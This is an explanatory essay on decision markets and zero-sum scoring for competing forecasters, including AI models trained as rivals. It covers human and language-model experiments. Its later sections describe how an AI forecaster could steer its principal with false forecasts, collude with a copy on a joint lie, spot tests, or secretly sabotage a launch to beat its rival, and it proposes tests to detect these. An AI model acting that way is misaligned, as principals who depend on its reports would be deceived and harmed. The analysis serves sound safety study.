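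The agent could try to fix this by occasionally choosing at random, but that risks disaster and, as Garrabrant notes, tests something slightly different from a deliberate choice. In another of his examples, the agent also receives a large reward if the market predicts that it will take 5. A random choice of 10 is unexpected, so it doesn't lower the prediction, and taking 10 always looks better. The agent learns to take 10 nearly every time, the market learns to predict this, and the agent loses the large reward. Random decisions in a decision market have the same limitation. A central bank that sometimes set interest rates by lottery would learn the effects of surprise changes, but people may react differently to changes they expect.

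Hudson thinks zero-sum competition could solve the problem of the untested disaster with minor changes to logical inductors. The designer would split each trader into two with the same knowledge and make their earnings sum to zero. Another participant in that discussion observed that a logical inductor already has a fixed pool of money, but traders with different knowledge share that pool, so a rich trader who alone knows something can still profit by steering the agent. Pairing would remove that motive. It would not settle what the prices for untaken actions mean, since those prices date from when the market was less sure what the agent would do. The designer would also have to keep the paired traders from learning to cooperate.

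A pair of traders might work if the price is the average of their forecasts. Suppose one trader forecasts 0.5 for taking 5 and zero for taking 10. The other can forecast zero for taking 5 and 1 for taking 10. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent takes 10 and the second trader wins. The mean rule works for two forecasters for the same reason.

However, the second trader must look for a profitable reply to the first, and the traders in a logical inductor are fixed programs. If both members of the pair run the same program, both will predict disaster from taking 10, and neither will ever lose money on that prediction. Some process would have to generate traders that exploit their partners' untested claims. Nobody appears to have published a proof that pairing works for logical inductors.

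### What people did in an experiment

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether people manipulate such markets when they can profit from it. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and excluded nearly half of them for failing a test on the rules.

Participants saw two urns of 100 balls and knew whether each held 32 or 68 black balls. A computer played the principal, whose goal was to draw a black ball, and ran a market for each urn. The participants traded with an automated market maker for eight rounds. In about half the rounds, the opening prices made it more profitable to get the worse urn chosen. The trading screen showed the expected profit in each market, and on average manipulation paid five times as much as honesty.

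In the first experiment, each participant traded alone under one of four rules:

| How the principal drew | Participants | Extra pricing error when manipulation paid | Worse urn had the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both urns | 67 | baseline | 17.4% |
| From one urn, by coin toss | 85 | −2.0 | 18.9% |
| Usually from the urn with the higher price | 134 | +5.8 | 21.5% |
| Always from the urn with the higher price | 112 | +5.7 | 21.8% |

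The pricing error is the sum of the errors in the two markets, in percentage points. The baseline error was about 33 points, so people priced badly even when they had no reason to lie. The increases of nearly 6 points are about 2.2 times their standard errors. The four groups showed no clear difference in rounds where manipulation wasn't profitable, so it appears that lone traders did manipulate, but not much.

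Teschner and colleagues conclude that a partly random choice doesn't deter manipulation and only leads to worse decisions. Under their random rule, the principal drew from the worse urn 40.2 per cent of the time. But the theorem by Chen and colleagues also requires the organiser to divide each payment by the probability of the choice, and Teschner and colleagues describe no such division, so their study isn't a fair test of the theorem. Without the division, a forecaster can still gain by lying, as the single forecaster did in the running example.

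The second experiment put 186 participants into pairs, and both members of each pair knew the contents of the urns. The principal chose either by coin toss or always by price. This time, the error was 0.6 points lower when the principal chose by price than by coin toss, and Teschner and colleagues report that adding the second trader eliminated manipulation.

That conclusion is too strong. The estimate has a standard error of 5.0, so the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 9. The second experiment found no manipulation, but it can't rule out an effect as large as the 7.8-point increase that the same comparison gave in the first experiment.

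Teschner and colleagues attribute any effect of the second trader to the risk that the other person might reverse a false price before the market closed. Hudson's proof relies on the same threat, that a rival can profit by exposing a lie. But these traders shared a subsidy and their payments did not sum to zero, so the experiment doesn't test whether relative scores remove the motive to steer. The participants also earned only about $2.40 each and had eight rounds to learn. Teschner and colleagues say they too felt tempted to trade honestly in trial runs because pushing a price towards the truth is a strong habit, which an AI system trained over millions of rounds may not have.

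People with more at stake seem to find the weakness. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, a market on political outcomes that awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed deadline. In the first month, traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, when other traders had no time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), which reports a large field experiment on ordinary prediction markets, argues that markets with more traders should be harder to manipulate. But suspicion can do harm even without manipulation. In a laboratory experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies.

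Some traders also have a stake in the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a forum post, considers organisations that adopt a proposal if the market expects it to raise the value of their digital tokens. It describes ways a proposer can push up the price for adoption without creating matching value for token holders. The post concludes that such a market isn't safe without human reviewers if anyone can submit proposals. Relative scores wouldn't solve this, since they also rely on forecasters caring only about their scores.

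### Which format to choose

Simultaneous reports are the better choice when the principal already knows whom to ask and can make sure the forecasters have the same information. The clearest case is two copies of an AI model with the same documents. The principal can pay a fixed fee instead of a subsidy, no forecaster can wait to move last, and the principal never has to take an action it believes is worse. A market would add little, because neither copy's prices would give the other new information.

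A market is more attractive when useful knowledge is scattered and the organiser doesn't know who has it. People with nothing to add can stay away, and the organiser pays for improvements to the forecast without having to judge anyone's expertise in advance. If the organiser can accept taking every action occasionally, as when choosing which studies to repeat, it should choose the action at random and scale the payments.

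If it can't, it has to accept some risk of steering. That risk is smaller when many informed people trade and nobody knows exactly when the market will close. Good opening prices also help, because a trader can't expect to earn more from steering than the divergence of the price they replace.

Hudson looked into combining the two formats by pairing the people who enter a decision market. The incentives worked, but Hudson saw little reason to run a market when the principal could ask the experts directly. Pairing also requires two people with the same information, which conflicts with the main reason to open a market, that people know different things.

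A more practical combination uses ordinary prediction markets for facts that the decision can't affect, such as next year's rainfall for a government choosing where to build a dam. Two forecasters who have seen those prices can then report on each option at the same time. Traders in the rainfall market have no decision to steer. The forecasters also start with more knowledge in common, though either may know something about a particular site that the other doesn't.

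## Training competing forecasters and testing them

Copies of one AI model are the easiest forecasters to keep equally informed. A developer can make them compete by turning the relative score into a training signal, and then has to check that the trained system behaves as the theory assumes.

### From a relative score to a training signal

Gradient descent makes each small correction in the direction that most improves the model's objective. If the principal chooses partly at random, a competing forecaster's objective is

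Σ (chance of taking action a) × (own score for a − rival's score for a).

A small change in a forecast affects this sum in two ways. It changes the model's own score, which rewards accuracy, and it changes the probability of each action, which can reward manipulation.

Hudson builds both competitors from a single model in one of two ways. In the exact version, the rival is a copy that makes the same predictions but is frozen, meaning that training treats its score as a constant. Otherwise the two scores would always cancel and the model would learn nothing. In the dropout version, the model makes two predictions, each with different parts randomly switched off. Training then updates the model once for each prediction, holding the other fixed.

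The exact version adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the copy's predictions. The dropout version needs two predictions and two updates at every step, but no second model. In a project report on Manifund, Hudson lists this saving among the main results. Training a separate rival would roughly double the computation and could leave one forecaster more able than the other, which would bring back the incentive to steer.

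The running example shows how the versions differ. Suppose the principal takes each action with probability proportional to e^(10 × forecast chance of success). The model forecasts 0.10 for action 1, whose true chance of success is 0.50, and correctly forecasts 0.25 for action 2. The table shows how quickly the objective changes under the logarithmic rule as the model raises its forecast for action 1. In the last row, the two dropout predictions for action 1 are 0.12 and 0.10. The principal uses the higher one, and the figures are for the forecaster that made it.

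| Training | Effect through accuracy | Effect through the decision | Forecast for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | +0.81 | −0.96 | falls |
| Against a frozen copy | +0.81 | 0 | rises |
| Dropout, 0.12 against 0.10 | +0.77 | +0.13 | rises |

A model trained alone can make a bad forecast worse, because raising the forecast would make it more accurate but would also make the principal more likely to take the action that the model predicts badly. If the forecast for action 2 stays at 25 per cent, a forecast for action 1 that starts below about 26 per cent falls to about 6 per cent. One that starts higher rises to about 47 per cent, which is still too low.

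Against a frozen copy, the score difference is zero for every action, so the model can gain only by forecasting more accurately, not by shifting the principal from one action to another. A programmer would get the same result by cutting the gradient through the decision, which means leaving the forecast's influence on the principal's choice out of the training calculation.

With dropout, the score difference is no longer zero. The forecaster that reports 0.12 is more accurate on action 1, so it gains if the principal takes that action, which pushes its forecast further up. If both forecasts were too high, the higher one would be less accurate, and the same effect would push it down. In this example, the forecast's influence on the decision speeds up the correction in both directions.

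Training by small corrections depends on the principal choosing partly at random. If the principal always takes the action that looks best, a small change in a forecast usually doesn't change the decision. Suppose both copies report 0.20 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, and the true probability for action 1 is 0.50. Either copy would gain 0.223 by reporting 0.50 for action 1, but it gains nothing by moving from 0.20 to 0.21, so training by small corrections never reaches 0.50. The developer can add some randomness to the principal's choices during training, or use a search method that tries entirely new reports rather than small changes.

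People are too slow to make the decisions for millions of training rounds, so the principal in training would usually be another program. The model could then learn to be honest only when the principal is a program.

### Hudson's two experiments

Hudson tested both versions in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the context. A neural network with random weights determines the true probabilities of the outcomes from the context and the action. The principal has randomly generated preferences. It combines the forecasts by the optimistic rule and chooses an action by a softmax, which gives every action some chance but favours those with higher expected utility. The forecasters train on the logarithmic score, and the gradient runs through the principal's decision, so training rewards any manipulation of that decision that helps the forecaster.

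The first experiment compared three models: one trained alone, one trained against a frozen copy and one trained with two dropout predictions. All three used dropout, so that dropout itself could not explain a difference between them. Hudson tracked three measures during training:

- accuracy weighted by each action's chance of being taken, which is what a lone forecaster tries to maximise
- accuracy averaged equally over all eight actions
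- the principal's utility.

The lone model did best on the first measure, but its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the principal's utility stopped improving. Both competing versions kept improving on all three measures and performed similarly. Hudson plots these results as curves and does not state the size of the differences in the text. The error bars show that each competing version differed significantly from the lone model in both accuracy and utility.

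Hudson's explanation is that manipulation compounds, as in the worked example. The less accurate the model's forecast for an action is, the more the model gains by keeping the principal from choosing that action, and the less it gains by correcting the forecast if the correction would make the action more likely.

In the second experiment, Hudson took a model that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train it to stop. Hudson compared the two competing versions with a third method, blocking the gradient from flowing through the decision. This resembles training on historical data, where a prediction can't affect what happened.

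The frozen copy and the cut gradient gave similar results, as expected from the calculation above. The dropout version removed manipulation faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the principal more utility. It was significantly better than the cut gradient but not significantly better than the frozen copy. Since those two methods are almost the same, the advantage of dropout is probably real but not large compared with the noise. Hudson's claim that competition removes manipulation better than removing the incentive therefore applies only to the dropout version.

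Hudson offers two guesses about the cause. In the published paper, he suggests that slight differences between the predictions free training from points where it would otherwise get stuck, because the more accurate forecaster gains from having an action tested. In the December 2024 preprint, he suggests instead that the principal takes a wider range of actions during training. Both could be true, since an incentive to test neglected actions would widen that range. A developer could separate the two explanations by cutting the gradient and making the principal choose more randomly. If this performed as well as the dropout version, the wider range would be enough to explain the gain.

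Hudson also repeated the experiments with several changes, none of which made a major difference:

- The principal averaged the forecasts instead of using the optimistic rule.
- The principal considered only actions with above-median expected utility.
- The quadratic rule replaced the logarithmic one.
- More than two forecasters competed.
- The model first trained on historical data.

The second change is the most informative because it leaves half of the actions with no chance of being taken. Unlike the cutoff at the average, the median cutoff also meets the three conditions for drawing only from acceptable actions. A principal might therefore get the same result without ever trying its worst options.

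### What a toy environment can establish

The first experiment shows that relative scores can remove a reward for manipulation where one exists. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces manipulative forecasters, because Hudson built the manipulation in by running the gradient through the decision, calling this the simplest way to produce it in a toy environment. Developers would not normally do this, and often could not, since they have no formula for how a person responds to a forecast.

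We could have predicted that result for the frozen copy without running the experiment, because the effect through the decision is exactly zero. The dropout version is a better test because the two predictions differ, so the reward for steering doesn't vanish and could have brought manipulation back.

Dropout is still a weak way to test forecasters with different information, because it gives neither one a lasting advantage on any particular action. A harder test would hide two of the eight context variables from one forecaster throughout training, which would give the other a lasting advantage wherever those variables mattered.

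The softmax principal also makes honesty easier to achieve, because every forecast has some chance of being tested. The main theorem is about a principal that always takes the best-looking action, and the closest case in the experiments is the median cutoff.

### Language models that bet against each other

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (July 2026) tested relative rewards on language models. It examines how to combine the forecasts of several models without access to their internals. Each model makes a forecast and places a wager, and models that wager more get more weight in the combined forecast.

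The language models themselves did not change during the experiments. A small neural network attached to each one read its internal state and learned how much to wager. The payment was

wager × (own score − the others' score − wager/2).

In the main version, "the others' score" is the average of their scores, weighted by their wagers. The last term discourages large bets, so the best wager equals the margin by which a model expects to beat the others. A model that expects to win by 0.2 should wager 0.2, for an expected profit of 0.02. A model that expects to lose should wager nothing. Under Lambert and colleagues' scheme, a player who expects to beat the average should instead wager as much as it can.

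This payment keeps honest forecasting optimal even when other players' wagers reveal information, but payments no longer balance exactly. The organiser can lose up to 0.5 on a question.

In the first set of tests, the competitors were copies of one medical model, and a randomly chosen copy received the research abstract needed to answer the question. In the other tests, four different models answered without extra material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The central system is a network trained with access to every model's internal state. The wagering scheme doesn't require this access.

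| Test | Best single model | Equal weights | Learned wagers | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research questions, four copies | 87.6 (with the abstract) | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Medical exam questions, four models | 79.8 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| General knowledge, four models | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |

The copies had learned to bet when they had the abstract and to bet almost nothing when they didn't. With eight copies, equal weighting fell to 67.2 per cent, while weighting by wager still gave 87.1. But the combined forecast's probabilities got worse as the pool grew, trailing the best single forecast on the quadratic score by 0.05 with four copies and by 0.12 with twelve.

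The study also included an artificial forecasting task in which useful evidence makes a good forecast less certain, so weighting the models by their confidence favours those with the least useful evidence. With four copies, the average divergence from the true probabilities was 0.61 for confidence weighting, 0.26 for equal weights and 0.02 for the learned wagers.

On the general-knowledge questions, all four models lost money on average, although for two of them the loss was within the margin of error. One cause is overconfidence, which makes a model bet when it shouldn't. After the researchers corrected one model's overconfidence, its average loss on the medical exam questions halved. It was still losing money, so models free to leave the competition might still have done so.

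The study is evidence that networks can learn from relative payments, but it doesn't test Hudson's mechanism. No decision depended on these forecasts, and the answers were already fixed. The payments also couldn't make the models more or less honest, because only the wagers could change.

The wager networks' results bear on Hudson's hope that models of similar ability will find it hard to guess each other's weaknesses. The networks learned from payouts alone to detect when their model had more information than its rivals. A forecaster would need to detect much the same differences to steer a principal towards its rival's mistakes. The networks succeeded most clearly when one copy of the model had an abstract and the others didn't, so giving every copy the same documents removes the advantage that is easiest to detect.

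### Does the model pursue its score?

Hudson's theorems describe forecasters whose only goal is to maximize their relative scores, but training a model on that score doesn't guarantee that it will have that goal. A developer can look for evidence that it does by having the model make forecasts for decisions in which a lone forecaster would gain by lying, first alone and then against a rival.

If the model lies when alone and stops when it has a rival, it is probably pursuing its score and competition is working. If it is honest both times, it may not be looking for profitable lies, or it may have recognised the test. If it lies both times, competition has failed, for example because the model has another goal or believes its rival will lie too.

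Relative scores can't show whether the forecasts are honest when the forecasters are copies. Two copies that tell the same lie both score zero, as they would if both were honest. The developer therefore has to test actions that the principal would not have taken, preferably in a simulation where a bad choice harms nobody. Suppose both copies give action 1 a 20 per cent chance of success, but its true chance is 50 per cent. If the developer forces that action 20 times, it will succeed about ten times. If the forecast were correct, ten or more successes would happen in only about one in 400 such tests.

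A shared goal is the most worrying alternative to score-seeking, because the game is zero-sum only in the scores. Two forecasters that both want the principal to take action 2 can both gain when it does. If both understate action 1 by reporting 0.20, either could score 0.223 by telling the truth, but neither will if each values action 2 at more than 0.223. Multiplying the scores by ten would raise that threshold to 2.23, but this helps only if the model weighs its score against its other aims as the calculation assumes.

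Training gives some protection against cooperation. A forecaster that often lowers its own score to help a rival will tend to stop, because training corrects it each time. The protection is weak against cooperation that is rare or begins only after training. It is weaker still against a joint lie about an action that nobody takes, since the lie lowers neither forecaster's score.

### Can it do more than report?

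Relative scores make a forecaster indifferent to which action the principal takes, but the forecaster still gains when its rival is wrong about the result. If it can also send messages, spend money or change files, it can make its rival wrong by influencing the result.

Suppose a product launch will go ahead regardless of the forecasts and has a 50 per cent chance of success. One forecaster secretly sabotages it, cutting the chance to 10 per cent, and reports 10 per cent. Its rival, unaware of the sabotage, reports 50 per cent. Under the logarithmic rule, the saboteur expects to outscore its rival by 0.368. A lone forecaster would gain the same amount from the sabotage, because it makes the result easier to predict, so competition does not reduce the incentive to sabotage in this case.

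Competition also gives a forecaster a new incentive to surprise its rival. Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of success, and one forecaster can secretly raise it to 50 per cent. A lone forecaster would lose 0.368 in expected log score by making the result less predictable, but a competitor whose rival still reports 10 per cent would gain 0.511. The intervention is helpful here, but the forecaster would have the same reason to make a safe operation dangerous.

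The developer should check every way the system can affect events, not just its forecasts. The safest design lets it return only probabilities. Many forecasting systems also need to search for information, and a tool that only reads documents is less risky than one that can post, trade or send email. Free-text explanations are also risky, because a persuasive one could change how people carry out an action after the principal has chosen it.

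### Do copies treat their reports as linked?

Two copies of a model will usually give the same answer to the same question. A copy could use this fact to predict that its rival will match any report it makes. The score difference would then be zero for every possible report, so the competition would give the copy no incentive to be honest.

In the joint lie described earlier, both copies report 0.20 for action 1. A copy that takes its rival's report as fixed expects to gain 0.223 by switching to 0.50, but a copy that expects its rival to make the same switch expects to gain nothing. The second copy is indifferent between switching and continuing to lie, so even the slightest preference for action 2 would be enough to make it keep lying.

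Philosophers disagree about which copy reasons correctly. A copy that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes, and its report doesn't cause the other copy's report. A copy that follows evidential decision theory also considers what its choice is evidence of, and its report is strong evidence of what the other copy will report. Hudson's equilibria require forecasters that follow causal decision theory.

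During training, the developer can impose this by freezing the rival, because the calculation then credits each report as if the other could not change. But a capable model may work out for itself what to report, and it may not treat its rival's report as fixed. Even an imperfect link between the two copies' choices matters. If a copy thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its rival will make the same switch, its expected gain from telling the truth falls from 0.223 to 0.022.

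A developer can test whether a model treats its own reports and its rival's as linked by fixing the rival's reports in advance and changing only what the model is told about who wrote them. In some trials it is told that the rival is an identical copy, and in others that the rival is an unrelated model. If its forecasts are less honest when it is told the rival is a copy, it is probably treating the reports as linked.

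Different models, or older versions of the same one, would weaken the link, but they would also be more likely to know different things, which copies were meant to prevent. When two copies fail the test, the developer could try training against a varied set of rivals that all have the same documents, then repeat the test with identical copies.
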